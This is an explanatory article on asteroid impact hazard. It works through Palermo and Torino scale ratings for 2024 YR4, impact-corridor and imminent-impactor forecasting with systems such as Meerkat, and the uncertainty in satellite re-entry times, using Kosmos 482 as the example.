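The product f × T is the number of such impacts astronomers would expect by chance before the date. A rating of 0 means the predicted impact is as likely as a random one of at least the same energy before that date. At −2 it is 100 times less likely, and at +2, 100 times more likely. According to *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, a NASA guide, events rated below −2 have no likely consequences, those between −2 and 0 merit careful monitoring, and those with positive ratings merit some concern.

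Energy appears only in the background rate, but the rating can also be read as a comparison of energies. Chesley and colleagues multiply P by E to get the expected energy of the predicted impact, then compare it with the total energy that random impacts of similar size would deliver on average by the same date. If "similar" means between E/1.87 and 1.87 × E, the ratio of the two is P/(f × T). A tenfold increase in energy therefore raises the rating by 0.8, compared with 1 for a tenfold increase in probability.

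### 2024 YR4 at its peak

Given its approach speed and the Earth's escape speed, 2024 YR4 would have hit at

√(13.26² + 11.18²) = 17.3 km per second

In January 2025 astronomers estimated from its brightness that the asteroid was somewhat over 50 metres across. Take 55 metres and the scale's standard density of 2.6 grams per cubic centimetre. Then:

- The mass is (π/6) × 2,600 × 55³ = 2.26 × 10⁸ kg, or 226,000 tonnes.
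- The energy is ½ × mass × speed² = 3.4 × 10¹⁶ joules, or 8.1 megatons.
- The background rate is f = 0.03 × 8.1^(−0.8) = 0.0056 a year, or one impact in about 180 years.
- From 18 February 2025 to 22 December 2032, T is 7.84 years, so f × T = 0.044.
- With P at its peak of 3.1%, the ratio is 0.031/0.044 = 0.70, and PS = log₁₀ 0.70 = −0.15.

The rating was therefore about −0.2, just below the background risk. It depends on the assumed size, ranging from −0.5 to +0.4 for the 40 to 90 metres in IAWN's notice. For the 60 metres that JWST later measured, it is about −0.1.

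Apophis had a slightly lower peak probability, 2.7%, but Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System* gives its highest Palermo rating as 1.10. The formula gives 0.95 for a diameter of 335 metres, and a somewhat larger assumed diameter would explain the difference. An impact by Apophis would have released over a hundred times as much energy, which adds about 1.6 to the rating, but the possible impact date was three times as far off, which subtracts 0.5.

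### Adding several dates

To combine several possible impacts, astronomers add the ratios and take the logarithm of the total:

PS_cum = log₁₀(10^PS₁ + 10^PS₂ + …)

Chesley and colleagues list eight possible impacts of the asteroid 2001 VK5 between 2011 and 2045. The two highest Palermo ratings are −0.62 and −1.53, which correspond to ratios of 0.24 and 0.03. The eight ratios add up to 0.30, so the cumulative rating is −0.52. The largest ratio usually makes up most of the sum, so even a long list of minor dates barely changes the rating.

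### Testing the background rate

The formula gives 180 years between impacts like the one 2024 YR4 would cause, which is hard to believe. Farnocchia's estimate is about 5,000 years, 28 times as long.

Chesley and colleagues chose f as a simple curve through impact rates that Clark Chapman and David Morrison published in 1994. Those rates came from a 1983 estimate based largely on lunar craters. Newer studies count the asteroids that surveys have found, correct for those the surveys missed, and multiply by the chance that each one hits the Earth. The table compares the Palermo formula with the results of one such study, *NEOMOD 3* (2024). The formula uses impact energy, so the table assumes a typical speed of 20 km per second and the standard density.

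| Diameter, at least | Interval from the Palermo formula | Interval from *NEOMOD 3* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 4 years | 40 years | 11 |
| 140 metres | 2,100 years | 20,000 years | 10 |
| 1 km | 240,000 years | 640,000 years | 3 |

The formula overestimates how often impacts happen at every size. For large asteroids, the newer counts agree closely enough to be sure of this. Harris and Chodas, in *The population of near-earth asteroids revisited and updated* (2021), estimate that there are 940 near-Earth asteroids larger than about a kilometre, while the estimate in *NEOMOD 3* is 830. Harris and Chodas warn that counts by diameter are much less certain than counts by brightness, because astronomers seldom know how much light an asteroid reflects.

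The rate for small objects is less settled. Satellite records of fireballs suggest that an object of 10 metres or more hits about every 10 years. *NEOMOD 2* (2023) found an interval of about 17 years for objects of roughly this size. *NEOMOD 3* gives 40 years and calls the gap between that figure and the fireball record a problem. Even the fireball interval is more than twice the one the formula gives.

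No rate in the table is for 55 metres. A straight line on a logarithmic graph between the 10-metre and 140-metre results gives about 2,200 years. D'Abramo's approximation from 2010 gives 750. The newer figures, 2,200 and 5,000 years, would change the rating of 2024 YR4 as follows:

- With 2,200 years, f × T is 7.84/2,200 = 0.0036, and PS = log₁₀(0.031/0.0036) = +0.9.
- With 5,000 years, f × T is 0.0016, and PS = log₁₀(0.031/0.0016) = +1.3.

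In February 2025, the predicted impact was probably 9 to 20 times as likely as a random impact of that size before the end of 2032, rather than slightly less likely. By the Palermo guide's descriptions, that would have moved it from meriting careful monitoring to meriting some concern. That rating would also have fitted better with the Torino advice for level 3, which recommended public attention because the date was less than a decade away.

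The correction depends on an asteroid's size, so a modern rate would also change how objects rank. It adds about 1.0 to the rating of a 140-metre asteroid but only 0.4 to that of a 1 km one. A 1 km asteroid at −2.0 now ranks above a 140-metre asteroid at −2.5. With the rates from *NEOMOD 3*, the larger would be at about −1.6 and the smaller at about −1.5, which would reverse their order.

There are reasons to keep the old formula. Ratings from 2002 and 2026 are comparable only if the background rate stays fixed, and a ranking needs only rough agreement about what is unusual. Chesley and colleagues also had a reason to count all impacts rather than only those by undiscovered asteroids, since the undiscovered share shrinks every year as surveys find more. But these reasons don't support reading a rating of 0 as "equal to the background", as the NASA guide does.

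### How the scales treat time

Chesley and colleagues object that the Torino scale gives the same level to an impact in 90 days and one in 90 years. Within the scale, timing affects only the advice attached to some levels, such as the ten-year condition at levels 3 and 4. The advice on government contingency planning applies within ten years at level 5 and within thirty at level 6. The scale also stops at 100 years, so the asteroid 1950 DA, whose possible impact is in 2880, has no Torino rating. *Assessment of the 2880 impact threat from asteroid (29075) 1950 DA* (2013) gives it a Palermo rating of −0.56, one of the highest at the time.

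An object's Palermo rating rises as the possible impact date approaches, even if nobody learns anything new. The scale compares the probability of the predicted impact with the chance of a random impact before that date, which is smaller over a week than over eight years. If 2024 YR4 had become unobservable when its impact probability peaked at 3.1%, and the probability had stayed there, its rating would have been −0.15 in February 2025, +0.7 a year before the date and +2.5 a week before it.

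T is the time to a single date. This suits most possible impacts, because each has a precise date, but a cumulative rating therefore does not show whether the risk falls in one year or, as with Bennu, is spread over many. Neither scale reflects where the object would fall. *Population Vulnerability Models for Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment* (2017) points out that the same impact would do far more damage near a large city than in an empty desert.

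The scales also leave out the date when telescopes can next improve the orbit. For 2024 YR4, that date was 2028 for ground-based telescopes, only four years before the possible impact.

### Equal ratings, different responses

Two asteroids in the table by Chesley and colleagues had almost the same Palermo rating:

| | 2001 PM9 | 1997 XF11 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible impact | 2005 | 2043 |
| Probability | 1 in 590,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
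| Energy | 11,000 megatons | 240,000 megatons |
| Palermo rating | −1.49 | −1.48 |
| Torino level | 0 | 1 |

The figures for 1997 XF11 use only the observations up to 4 March 1998, before the 1990 films were found. 2001 PM9 would have been less dangerous if it hit, but its possible impact was only about three years away, and the two differences cancelled out. The Torino scale rated 1997 XF11 higher, although governments would have had four decades to respond if further observations had confirmed its impact, compared with three years for 2001 PM9.

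A more recent pair differs in whether astronomers can observe the asteroids again. According to ESA, the asteroid 2026 WM3 reached a rating of −3.5 for its possible impact in 2045. An example in the JPL guide to Sentry's data gives the asteroid 1994 GK a cumulative rating of −3.61, from eight possible impacts between 2050 and 2067. Astronomers could observe 2026 WM3 again, and its impact probability began to fall within days. Nobody has seen 1994 GK since 10 April 1994, and its position is too uncertain for any telescope to follow it. Astronomers can only search old images or wait for a survey to come across it.

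The Palermo rating of 1994 GK also shows how much a rating can depend on the method of calculation. Chesley and colleagues rated the object −5.08 in 2002. Its total impact probability has since risen from about 4 in a million to 70 in a million without any new observations, and this rise accounts for most of the change in its rating. The probability likely rose because the later calculation weighted the few observations differently and used a different search method.

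### Proposals for a better scale

Chesley and colleagues criticise the Torino scale for leaving out the time until impact and for using only whole numbers, since two nearly identical cases can fall on opposite sides of a boundary and very different ones can share a level. They also note that the scale assigns 0 to every impact below one megaton, which hides differences that specialists want to see. They add that this simplicity makes the scale more effective with the public.

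Similar complaints followed 2024 YR4. The BS Detector's blog post *Scaling Surprise in the Southern Skies* notes that levels 2 and 6 share a border, so a tiny change in probability can move an object up four levels. On the current scale, a 25-metre asteroid with a 99% chance of hitting would be at level 8, while one over 5 km across with a 98% chance would be at level 7. The post proposes multiplying the probability by the impact energy and adding a level for each factor of ten, starting from 0.01 megatons. At their peak probabilities, 2024 YR4 would have scored 0.25 megatons, or level 2, and Apophis about 25 megatons, or level 4.

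This product is the expected energy that Chesley and colleagues defined in 2002. Because it leaves out time, a scale based on it cannot separate a danger to people living now from one in the remote future. In one of their examples, the asteroid Eros may have a chance of about one in a million of hitting the Earth roughly a million years from now. Its expected energy is 160 megatons, over six times that of Apophis at its peak, so the proposed scale would put it at level 5, although its Palermo rating is −3.9.

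In 2003 Brian Marsden proposed the Purgatorio Ratio, which compares the length of the observed path with the time until the possible impact. It gives some indication of the orbit's quality, which neither of the main scales does directly. Rayl reports that astronomers have used it less than the Torino scale. IAWN's *Supporting Documents* also lists a graduate student's report for ESA containing a scale that "many think would be more useful" for the public than either main scale.

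### How the public and the press read the scales

Hardly any research has tested how people understand the ratings. The 2005 rewording was based on complaints and on the experience of astronomers who dealt with reporters. Binzel's account of how the public understood "careful monitoring" is plausible, but he invented the scale, and his account is not based on a survey.

The press has often described the levels loosely. In 2005 Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* said that the public should pay attention only to a chance above 1 in 100 of regional damage within a decade. The official text recommends the same for local destruction, the category that applied to 2024 YR4. In early 2025 ESA's newsletter described level 3 as "meriting attention by astronomers", but for an object due in under eight years the scale also advises attention by the public. Universe Today's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Was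 Earth's First Real-Life Defense Test* makes level 3 sound more alarming than it is. It colours the level orange instead of yellow and labels it "Concerning", close to the wording that astronomers had dropped twenty years earlier.

These cases show what journalists wrote but don't tell us what readers believed. An article in The Conversation argues that the impact probability of 2024 YR4 without context may not have given the public useful guidance. It suggests waiting for more data or introducing new measures, but tests neither idea. *Popular Impact* (Melamed, Rao and colleagues, 2023) used a survey experiment to study public opinion and planetary defence planning, after the asteroid 2023 DW had drawn attention by joining the risk lists. *Preparedness Stakeholder Perception of Near-Earth Object Risk* (Wier and McAleavy, 2026) describes a plan to interview emergency managers about how they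 understand asteroid risk, starting in spring 2027.

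## From impact time to place on the ground

Astronomers knew the hour when 2024 YR4 might hit the Earth, but not which continent it might hit. The impact risk corridor in IAWN's notice stretched about halfway round the world, from the eastern Pacific to South Asia, so the asteroid could have hit open ocean or a crowded city.

### From the target plane to the map

The strip of possible positions on the target plane crosses the disc of the enlarged Earth, so the orbits that hit form a line from one edge of the disc to the other. An asteroid that arrives early hits the morning side of the Earth, which faces forwards along the Earth's orbit, and one that arrives late hits the evening side.

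A rough calculation gives the ends of this line for 2024 YR4. At 14:02 UTC in late December, it is noon at about 30° W. The asteroid would have come from the Sun's side and from behind, at 63 degrees to the Earth's direction of motion. The point directly beneath its approach was therefore 90 − 63 = 27 degrees east of the noon line, at about 3° W. Gravity bends the paths, so an asteroid that only just grazes the Earth touches it beyond the edge of the face it approached. The angle φ between the centre of that face and the grazing point is given by

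cos φ = −1 / (1 + 2v∞²/v_esc²)

At an approach speed of 13.26 km per second, φ is 105 degrees. If the line ran along the equator of a motionless Earth, it would stretch from 108° W to 102° E.

But the Earth turns a quarter of a degree a minute, or about 28 km at the equator. Impacts at the two ends of the line would be about 21 minutes apart, roughly twice the length of the impact window. In that time the Earth turns 5.3 degrees, or 590 km at the equator, which brings the late, eastern end of the corridor closer to the western end. The result is close to the range in IAWN's notice.

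Because the Earth rotates, astronomers also need the impact time before they can draw a corridor. The target plane gives positions in space, and the time determines which longitude lies beneath them. An error of one hour would shift the whole corridor by 15 degrees of longitude, enough to move its end from India to the Arabian Sea. The Moon's surface turns about a hundred times more slowly, at 0.28 km a minute, so rotation made almost no difference to the track when Wiegert and colleagues plotted 410 possible impact sites for 2024 YR4 on the Moon.

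*Use of the Semilinear Method* describes how to turn one impacting orbit into a point on the map. Dimare, Del Vigna and colleagues (2020), in *Use of the Semilinear Method to predict the Impact Corridor on Ground*, do this in three steps:

1. They find the time at which the orbit reaches a chosen height above the ground.
2. They calculate the asteroid's position at that time.
3. They convert the position to latitude and longitude.

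They repeat this for heights from 100 km down to the ground, because an asteroid that comes in at a slant also moves horizontally as it falls. One descending at 51 degrees travels about 80 km horizontally from a height of 100 km. The method follows only the orbits along the boundary of the possible region, so it needs about 100,000 times fewer orbits than Monte Carlo sampling and takes less than a minute. The team uses it only for impact probabilities above 1 in 1,000.

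### Why the corridor stays long

Each minute of delay moved 2024 YR4's point on the target plane by about 1,600 km, so predicting the impact site to within 100 km would have required knowing the arrival time to within about four seconds. The standard deviation of the arrival time was 4.9 hours on 29 January 2025 and still 1.6 hours when the impact probability peaked. Both are far longer than the impact window, so the possible impact sites covered the whole corridor on both dates, even though new observations had more than doubled the probability.

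The corridor shortens only when the strip of possible positions is about as short as the Earth's disc is wide. Even at an impact probability of 50%, with a sigma of about eight minutes, an arrival at either end of the line would have been 80% as likely as one in the middle. Astronomers would therefore normally be almost certain of an impact before they could say which country the object would hit.

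Emergency-preparedness exercises follow the same course. For the fictional asteroid 2024 PDC25, CNEOS describes an uncertainty region hundreds of times as long as the Earth's diameter but only about 100 km wide. NASA's first risk assessment covered areas from South Africa to the Barents Sea. In the scenario, a spacecraft then flew past the asteroid in April 2028 and measured its position, which raised the impact probability to 100%. NASA's next assessment put the damage in Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo or both.

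In a newer exercise with the asteroid 2026 PDC27, the impact probability is already 19%, yet NASA lists areas at risk from the United States to Turkey. If the best estimate is in the middle of the window, a 19% probability means sigma is about twice the length of the window, which is still too long to exclude either end of the corridor.

### Objects that do hit

Astronomers can check their forecasts for imminent impactors within hours, but they will never be able to check the corridor for 2024 YR4, because it will miss the Earth. *The fall of asteroid 2024 XA1 and the location of possible meteorites* (Gianotto, Carbognani and colleagues, 2025) lists the first eleven imminent impactors, from 2008 TC3 in October 2008 to 2024 XA1 in December 2024. ESA recorded none in 2025. Two more followed in 2026, and *Just hours before impact* (BBC Sky at Night Magazine, 2026) counts the second, in September,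 as the thirteenth.

IAWN issues warnings only for objects larger than about ten metres, and all thirteen were smaller, so ESA and NASA publicise these impacts themselves.

Such objects are usually too faint to see until they are close. By then, astronomers may have only three or four positions, taken within half an hour. These give the asteroid's direction and its motion across the sky, which together supply four of the six numbers needed to define an orbit. The other two, its distance and its speed along the line of sight, remain unknown, because a slow object nearby and a faster one farther away can look the same over such a short time. The usual least-squares fit often fails on such data.

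### Systematic ranging

Farnocchia, Chesley and Micheli (2015), in *Systematic ranging and late warning asteroid impacts*, get round the problem by trying all plausible values of the two unknown numbers. JPL's Scout system uses this method, as does Meerkat, which ESA has run since 2021. Drury, Gianotto and colleagues (2026), in *The ESA Meerkat Asteroid Guard*, explain the steps:

1. Meerkat sets up a grid of 160 distances by 160 line-of-sight speeds, or 25,600 combinations. The distances start at 15,000 km.
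2. For each combination, it adjusts the other four numbers until the orbit fits the observations as well as possible.
3. It gives each orbit a weight of exp(−Q/2), where Q is the sum of squared residuals, multiplied by a factor for how common such objects are. Orbits that are not bound to the Sun get a weight of zero.
4. It follows every orbit for 30 days and notes which ones hit the Earth.
5. It divides the total weight of the orbits that hit by the total weight of all of them. The result is the impact score.
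6. It draws 1,000 sample orbits according to the weights and maps their impact times and places.

The factor in step 3 is

ρ^(2 − 5η), with η = 0.41

where ρ is the distance. There is more space at greater distances, which accounts for the 2. But an object of a given apparent brightness must be larger if it is further away, and large objects are rarer, which accounts for −5η. The two nearly cancel, leaving ρ^(−0.05), so the factor hardly favours any distance. Drury and colleagues acknowledge that this choice has a significant effect on the results.

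Meerkat checks for new data every 45 seconds on the Minor Planet Center's confirmation page, which lists unconfirmed objects. It e-mails its subscribers, mainly observers and researchers, if the impact score exceeds 10% or the average predicted closest approach is less than seven Earth radii. An alert takes 56 seconds on average. Objects that last scored 10% or more go to the front of the queue, followed by those above 1%.

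If the score exceeds 60%, Meerkat also estimates the asteroid's impact speed, its entry angle and when it will enter the Earth's shadow, where telescopes can no longer see it. If new data bring an object back below the alert thresholds, subscribers receive an all-clear.

ESA also passes objects with a score above 10% and more than four observations to Aegis, which fits a full orbit and calculates the impact corridor. Scout, NEODyS's NEOScan and a system at the Minor Planet Center monitor the same page independently.

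### From 1% to 100% in two hours

A telescope in Arizona discovered 2024 XA1 at 05:54 UTC on 3 December 2024. From the first four positions, every warning system calculated less than a 1% chance that it would hit the Earth. About an hour after the discovery, another telescope in Arizona measured four more positions. At 07:50 UTC, Meerkat sent an alert with an impact score of 100%.

The extra time mattered because the Earth's rotation carries a telescope along a curve, which makes a nearby asteroid's track across the sky bend slightly. The closer the asteroid is, the more its track bends. The eight positions covered 1.6 hours, during which Arizona's path departed from a straight line by about 120 km. At 2024 XA1's distance of about 420,000 km, this shifts the track by about 58 arcseconds, far more than a typical measurement error. Over 20 minutes, the departure would have been only 5 km and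 the shift about 2.5 arcseconds. Telescopes on other continents reduce the uncertainty further because they observe the asteroid from more widely separated places.

The probability often rises this fast. 2024 RW1, discovered in September 2024, had an impact score of 20.3% with four observations and 100% with eight, a rise that took less than an hour according to ESA's *2024 RW1*. 2022 WJ1 went from 21.3% to a confirmed impact in under half an hour.

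Without new observations, the probability can stay low even for an asteroid that is about to hit. ATLAS found 2019 MO eleven hours before its impact, but nobody followed it up. Farnocchia, Chesley and colleagues (2022) give its impact probability from the discovery data as 0.4% in *The Scout short-arc orbit determination and impact hazard assessment system*.

### Predicted and observed times

Chow, Jurić and colleagues (2026), in *Predictions of Imminent Earth Impactors Discovered by LSST*, list the recorded impact times of the first eleven objects. For four of them, the table compares these times with Meerkat's forecasts:

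| Object | Observations used | Predicted time (UTC) | Recorded time (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 EB5 | 14 | 21:21 to 21:25 | 21:22:45 |
| 2023 CX1 | 7 | 02:00 to 04:00 | 02:59:13 |
| 2024 BX1 | 7 | 23:54 to 02:31 | 00:32:38 |
| 2024 BX1 | 10 | 00:26 to 00:36 | 00:32:38 |
| 2024 XA1 | 8 | 15:38 to 17:06 | 16:14:52 |
| 2024 XA1 | 40 | 16:14:53 ± 9 seconds | 16:14:52 |

The early forecasts for 2024 BX1 were almost the opposite of those for 2024 YR4, which gave a low probability of impact but a precise time. From only seven observations, Meerkat calculated that 2024 BX1 was certain to hit, but the possible impact times covered more than two and a half hours. A few positions from one evening leave an asteroid's distance and speed uncertain, and it may arrive sooner if it is nearer.

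As the uncertainty in 2024 BX1's impact time shrank, so did the uncertainty in its impact location. The first map covered an area between Sweden and Germany. Seventeen minutes later, a second forecast put the impact about 50 km west of Berlin. The asteroid came down near Nennhausen, west of the city, and searchers found meteorites close by.

For 2024 XA1, the one-sigma uncertainty in the impact position fell from about 400 km at first to less than 10 km after 33 observations and about 1 km at the time of impact. The last forecast before the impact had a timing error of nine seconds, in which the Earth's surface at that latitude rotates about 2 km. Gianotto and colleagues later recomputed the orbit from 79 observations and reduced the uncertainty to 220 metres.

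The recorded time for 2024 XA1 is a weak test of the forecast, because it comes from that recomputed orbit, which uses most of the same observations as the forecast. Better evidence comes from a live webcam in Lensk, Siberia. ESA's astronomers chose it in advance because it faced the predicted direction of entry, and it showed the fireball at the predicted time.

Satellites and people on the ground have independently checked the calculations for other objects. For 2008 TC3, JPL forecast an entry over northern Sudan at about 02:46 UTC. Chow and colleagues give the recorded time as 02:45:40, and searchers found meteorites in the Nubian Desert. For 2023 CX1, Chow and colleagues cite a study in which the paths calculated from telescope data and from the fireball agreed to within 18 metres.

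These forecasts are for the asteroid's path before the atmosphere slows it. Fragments of 2024 XA1 probably fell about 13 km short of where the asteroid would have landed without air resistance, and spread over 6 to 10 km depending on how strong the rock was. Nobody has found any, because taiga covers the area.

### The two impactors of 2026

JPL's SynTrack telescopes in California discovered 2026 JN4 on 15 May 2026, about three hours before its predicted impact. The Sun was rising over the United States, and observers measured only six positions. The International Meteor Organization's *2026 JN4 12th asteroid discovered before atmospheric entry* gives a predicted impact time of about 13:42 UTC and a possible impact area from north-western Australia to Micronesia.

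ESA's *2026 JN4* gives a corridor more than 4,500 km long. ESA at first left the object off its list of past impactors but now counts it as the twelfth. The only witness, in Darwin, saw a bright fireball at the right time and in the right direction. No camera, satellite or other instrument recorded the fireball, so the sighting is weak evidence of where the impact happened.

The Mount Lemmon Observatory in Arizona found 2026 RW1, an asteroid about 80 cm across, six hours before it hit on 6 September. ESA's *Imminent Impactors* lists an impact time of 16:12:15 UTC from 11 observations and 16:07:15 UTC from 13. The Earth's rotation carries a point on the equator about 140 km in those five minutes, enough to move the impact site noticeably.

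*2026 RW1 = CERNQ52* (Devillepoix, 2026) describes an attempt to photograph the impact. Most of the region near the predicted impact point, over the Timor Sea, was cloudy. The nearest clear sky was 780 km away at Broome in Western Australia, where a photographer agreed to point a camera at the north-western horizon and take an exposure every 15 seconds. One frame, taken at the predicted time, showed a faint fireball about one degree above the horizon, in a direction that matched Scout's corridor. A much brighter fireball in another frame was 20 minutes late and 45 degrees from the predicted direction. The photograph of the faint fireball confirmed the forecast but could not give the exact impact point, because a single photograph shows a fireball's direction but not its distance.

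### Meerkat's record

Meerkat has sent alerts for all nine imminent impactors since it began operating in 2021, but its alert for 2024 UQ came too late to be useful. ATLAS observed the asteroid less than two hours before impact and, according to ESA's *2024 UQ*, did not report the positions until ten hours after taking them. Meerkat calculated an impact score of 99.8% within minutes of the report, almost nine hours after the asteroid had hit the Pacific.

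Some alerts are for near misses. The asteroid 2023 BU had an initial impact score of 53%, which fell to 21% and then to zero as the time spanned by the observations grew from 1.2 to 4.3 hours. It passed 3,606 km above the Earth's surface five days later. 2024 XA started at 22%, but observers ruled out an impact half an hour after the alert, and the asteroid missed by 1,322 km.

Other alerts result from poor data. If the observations cover less than about six minutes, almost every distance and speed fits equally well, and the score depends mainly on the assumed factor in step 3. GHN0878 scored 66.7% from three observations, and astronomers lost track of it. SVO005 scored 100% but was not a real object. In such cases, the possible impact sites often form a line pointing towards the telescope that made the discovery, which helps analysts recognise these alerts. Meerkat now adds a warning to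 alerts based on less than six minutes of observations.

Drury and colleagues describe seven real or possible asteroids with initial scores between 15% and 67%. The scores add up to 2.2 expected impacts, and two of the seven are known to have hit. This is a reasonable match, but the team chose these cases as examples, so the match cannot show how reliable the scores are in general.

### Longer warnings from the Rubin Observatory

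The longest warning so far was about 21 hours, for 2014 AA. The eight-metre telescope at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, designed for a ten-year survey of the sky, should detect small asteroids further from the Earth. To estimate how much warning it could give, Chow and colleagues took 343 fireballs that US government satellites recorded between 1994 and 2026. They traced each object's path back into space and simulated which ones the survey would have found.

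The survey would have discovered 14 of the 343 before impact. The median discovery would have come 1.57 days before impact, and the median first image 3.06 days before. About a quarter of the 14 would have been found more than a week before impact, and one 23 days before. By the study's estimate, which allows for gaps in the satellite records, the survey will discover one or two imminent impactors a year, about 4% of all those at least a metre across. This would nearly double the recent discovery rate.

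These figures depend on a search method that the observatory was not yet using when the paper appeared. By default, its software requires detections of an object on three nights within 15 days, which is too slow for most imminent impactors. The new method would link two streaks from a single night if their lengths and directions match. Eight of the 14 simulated discoveries depended on it. The observatory would also have to publish these detections within hours, or ideally minutes, for other telescopes to follow them up.

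Ten of the 14 would have hit the Southern Hemisphere, where Rubin is located. Ten of the first 11 imminent impactors hit the Northern Hemisphere, because the telescopes that found them are there. The simulated objects were mostly between one and ten metres across, too small for an IAWN warning. A companion study, *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (2026), covers larger simulated impactors.

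## When the impact time is poorly known

Astronomers could time a possible impact by 2024 YR4 to within minutes because the asteroid could hit only while the Earth was passing the place where their orbits met. Such precise timing is possible only if the two bodies cross quickly at a definite place. An asteroid whose orbit resembles the Earth's can stay nearby for months. A satellite in low orbit is always near the Earth, and although it will certainly fall, nobody can say exactly when.

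### An asteroid that keeps pace with the Earth

The asteroid 2000 SG344, which the LINEAR survey discovered in September 2000, takes nearly a year to orbit the Sun. Its orbit has almost no tilt, and its farthest point from the Sun lies just outside the Earth's orbit. The asteroid therefore moves in almost the same direction as the Earth and at almost the same speed, so it approaches at only 1.4 km per second, roughly a tenth of 2024 YR4's approach speed.

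Sentry-II searches for encounters within 0.1 au of the Earth. 2024 YR4 would cross that zone in about 26 days, but 2000 SG344, at a steady 1.4 km per second, would take about eight months. The possible encounters of 2000 SG344 therefore merge after a close approach in 2071, and Roa and colleagues found that Sentry-II could no longer separate one from the next.

The possible impacts that come before the dates merge are still fairly easy to date. Vavilov and Hestroffer give the most likely one, on 16 September 2071, a probability of about 1 in 970, and one six days earlier about 1 in 6,000. Together they make up more than a third of the asteroid's total risk.

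For 2082, NEOForCE lists seven possible impacts between 29 June and 9 September, while Sentry-II lists only one, in September. About 90% of the impact probability that NEOForCE finds for that year falls between 3 and 9 September. Overall, NEOForCE lists 1,363 possible impacts and Sentry-II lists 300, but the counts are much closer for those with a probability above 1 in a million, at 172 and 138 respectively.

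Each entry still has a date, to a tenth of a day, because it belongs to one simulated orbit. But astronomers cannot give a single date for the whole encounter, as they could for 2024 YR4. Even one entry is less precise than usual, because at 1.4 km per second gravity makes the Earth's effective radius eight times its real radius, about 51,000 km, so the formula for the impact window gives almost an hour.

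The formula is doubtful at this speed, because it assumes that both bodies move in straight lines during the encounter. Astronomers usually set up the target plane when the asteroid enters the Earth's sphere of influence, the region out to about 925,000 km in which the Earth's gravity dominates the asteroid's path. 2000 SG344 would need more than a week to cover that distance, and in a week the Earth travels about 7 degrees around the Sun.

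For 18 September 2069, NEOForCE found an orbit that hits the Earth, but the usual calculation gave an impact probability of zero. Vavilov and Hestroffer now follow such orbits to their closest approach and work out the target plane from there. This gives a probability of 2.0 in 10 million, close to Sentry-II's 2.2 in 10 million.

The asteroid 2020 CD3 is a more extreme case. It could hit the Earth in September 2082, during an encounter in which the Earth would temporarily capture it. Roa and colleagues followed a million sample orbits and confirmed that the hits all belong to a single virtual impactor, but the time of closest approach is uncertain by several days. A captured object travels around the Sun with the Earth, so the Earth does not leave it behind after a few minutes.

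### Why a satellite's fall is hard to time

A satellite in low orbit also travels with the Earth, and it comes down when air resistance has removed enough of its energy. Because this decay sets the time of impact, astronomers can be certain that the satellite will hit the Earth long before they know when. For objects whose impact time is set by the Earth's motion instead, they can know the time of a possible impact long before they know whether it will happen.

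Thin air extends to the heights at which satellites orbit. It slows a satellite, which sinks into denser air and slows faster, until it breaks up at a height of roughly 80 km. The time it has left is approximately

T = K × m / (C × A × ρ)

where m is the satellite's mass, A is the area it presents to the air, C is a drag coefficient that depends on its shape, ρ is the density of the air, and K depends on the orbit. If the air is 20% denser than forecasters assumed, the satellite comes down after five-sixths of the predicted time. If the air is 20% thinner, the satellite stays up a quarter longer. A given percentage error in the drag therefore produces a similar percentage error in the time remaining, whether that is a month or an hour.

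The air density is uncertain because radiation and particles from the Sun heat the upper atmosphere, which expands and makes the air at a satellite's height denser. Forecasters must predict both the Sun's activity and the atmosphere's response. SPENVIS's *Atmosphere model uncertainties and limitations*, a guide for spacecraft engineers, puts the error of one widely used model at 15% in average conditions and 100% for brief or local changes.

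The area is uncertain because satellites and rocket stages tumble. A long rocket stage meets far more air when it flies sideways than end-on, and forecasters cannot predict how it will turn.

The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, gives the error in a predicted re-entry time as 20% of the time remaining. The error is two days either way for a prediction made ten days ahead, and almost five hours for one made a day ahead. At the start of the last revolution, which takes about 90 minutes, the error is still 18 minutes, during which the object travels more than 8,000 km.

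An hour is two-thirds of a 90-minute revolution, so an error of one hour moves the place of re-entry by

60/90 × 40,000 km ≈ 27,000 km

along the object's path. By the 20% rule, forecasters are still uncertain by an hour either way when the object has five hours left. The two hours between the earliest and latest times cover one and a third revolutions, so the object could come down on any side of the Earth. *Assessing the Risk and the Uncertainty*, an analysis of past international re-entry exercises, likewise found that the position could be uncertain by more than a full revolution in the last few hours.

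### Kosmos 482

The Soviet Union launched Kosmos 482 towards Venus in 1972, but the probe never left Earth orbit. Its landing capsule, which was about a metre across and weighed 495 kg, stayed up for 53 years and re-entered on 10 May 2025. Engineers had built it to survive Venus's atmosphere, so it probably reached the Earth's surface nearly intact.

ESA published a series of forecasts in the last three days:

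| Published (UTC) | Predicted time on 10 May (UTC) | Margin | Time remaining | Margin as a share of time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May, 12:00 | 06:18 | ±18.1 hours | 66 hours | 27% |
| 8 May, 07:00 | 07:12 | ±13.7 hours | 48 hours | 28% |
| 8 May, 16:30 | 08:16 | ±8.6 hours | 40 hours | 22% |
| 9 May, 10:12 | 06:26 | ±4.4 hours | 20 hours | 21% |
| 9 May, 17:15 | 06:37 | ±3.3 hours | 13 hours | 25% |

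The margin shrank more than fivefold but stayed between a fifth and just over a quarter of the time remaining. It was above a fifth probably because each forecast started from an orbit that radars had measured some hours earlier.

Other organisations' margins also narrowed. The Aerospace Corporation's *COSMOS 482 Descent Craft (ID 6073)* (2025) gives an early forecast of 18:29 UTC on 10 May, plus or minus 57 hours. Under the 20% rule, that margin corresponds to a forecast made about twelve days ahead. On 7 May the European Union's tracking network, EU SST (2025), predicted 04:28 UTC, plus or minus 13 hours.

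Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands compared the final estimates in The Space Review's *Raiders of the Lost Venus Probe* (2025):

| Organisation | Estimated time on 10 May (UTC) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| US military tracking centre | 05:32 | ±12 minutes |
| EU SST | 06:04 | ±20 minutes |
| ESA | 06:16 | ±22 minutes |
| Roscosmos (Russian space agency) | 06:24 | none given |
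| The Aerospace Corporation | 06:29 | ±120 minutes |
| Delft University of Technology | 06:40 | ±91 minutes |

A German radar detected the capsule at 06:04 UTC, so the American estimate, which had the narrowest margin, was wrong. The detection also rules out the first half of EU SST's window. The capsule did not appear when it was next due over Germany, at 07:32, so it must have come down in the 88 minutes between, which was long enough for it to orbit the Earth once.

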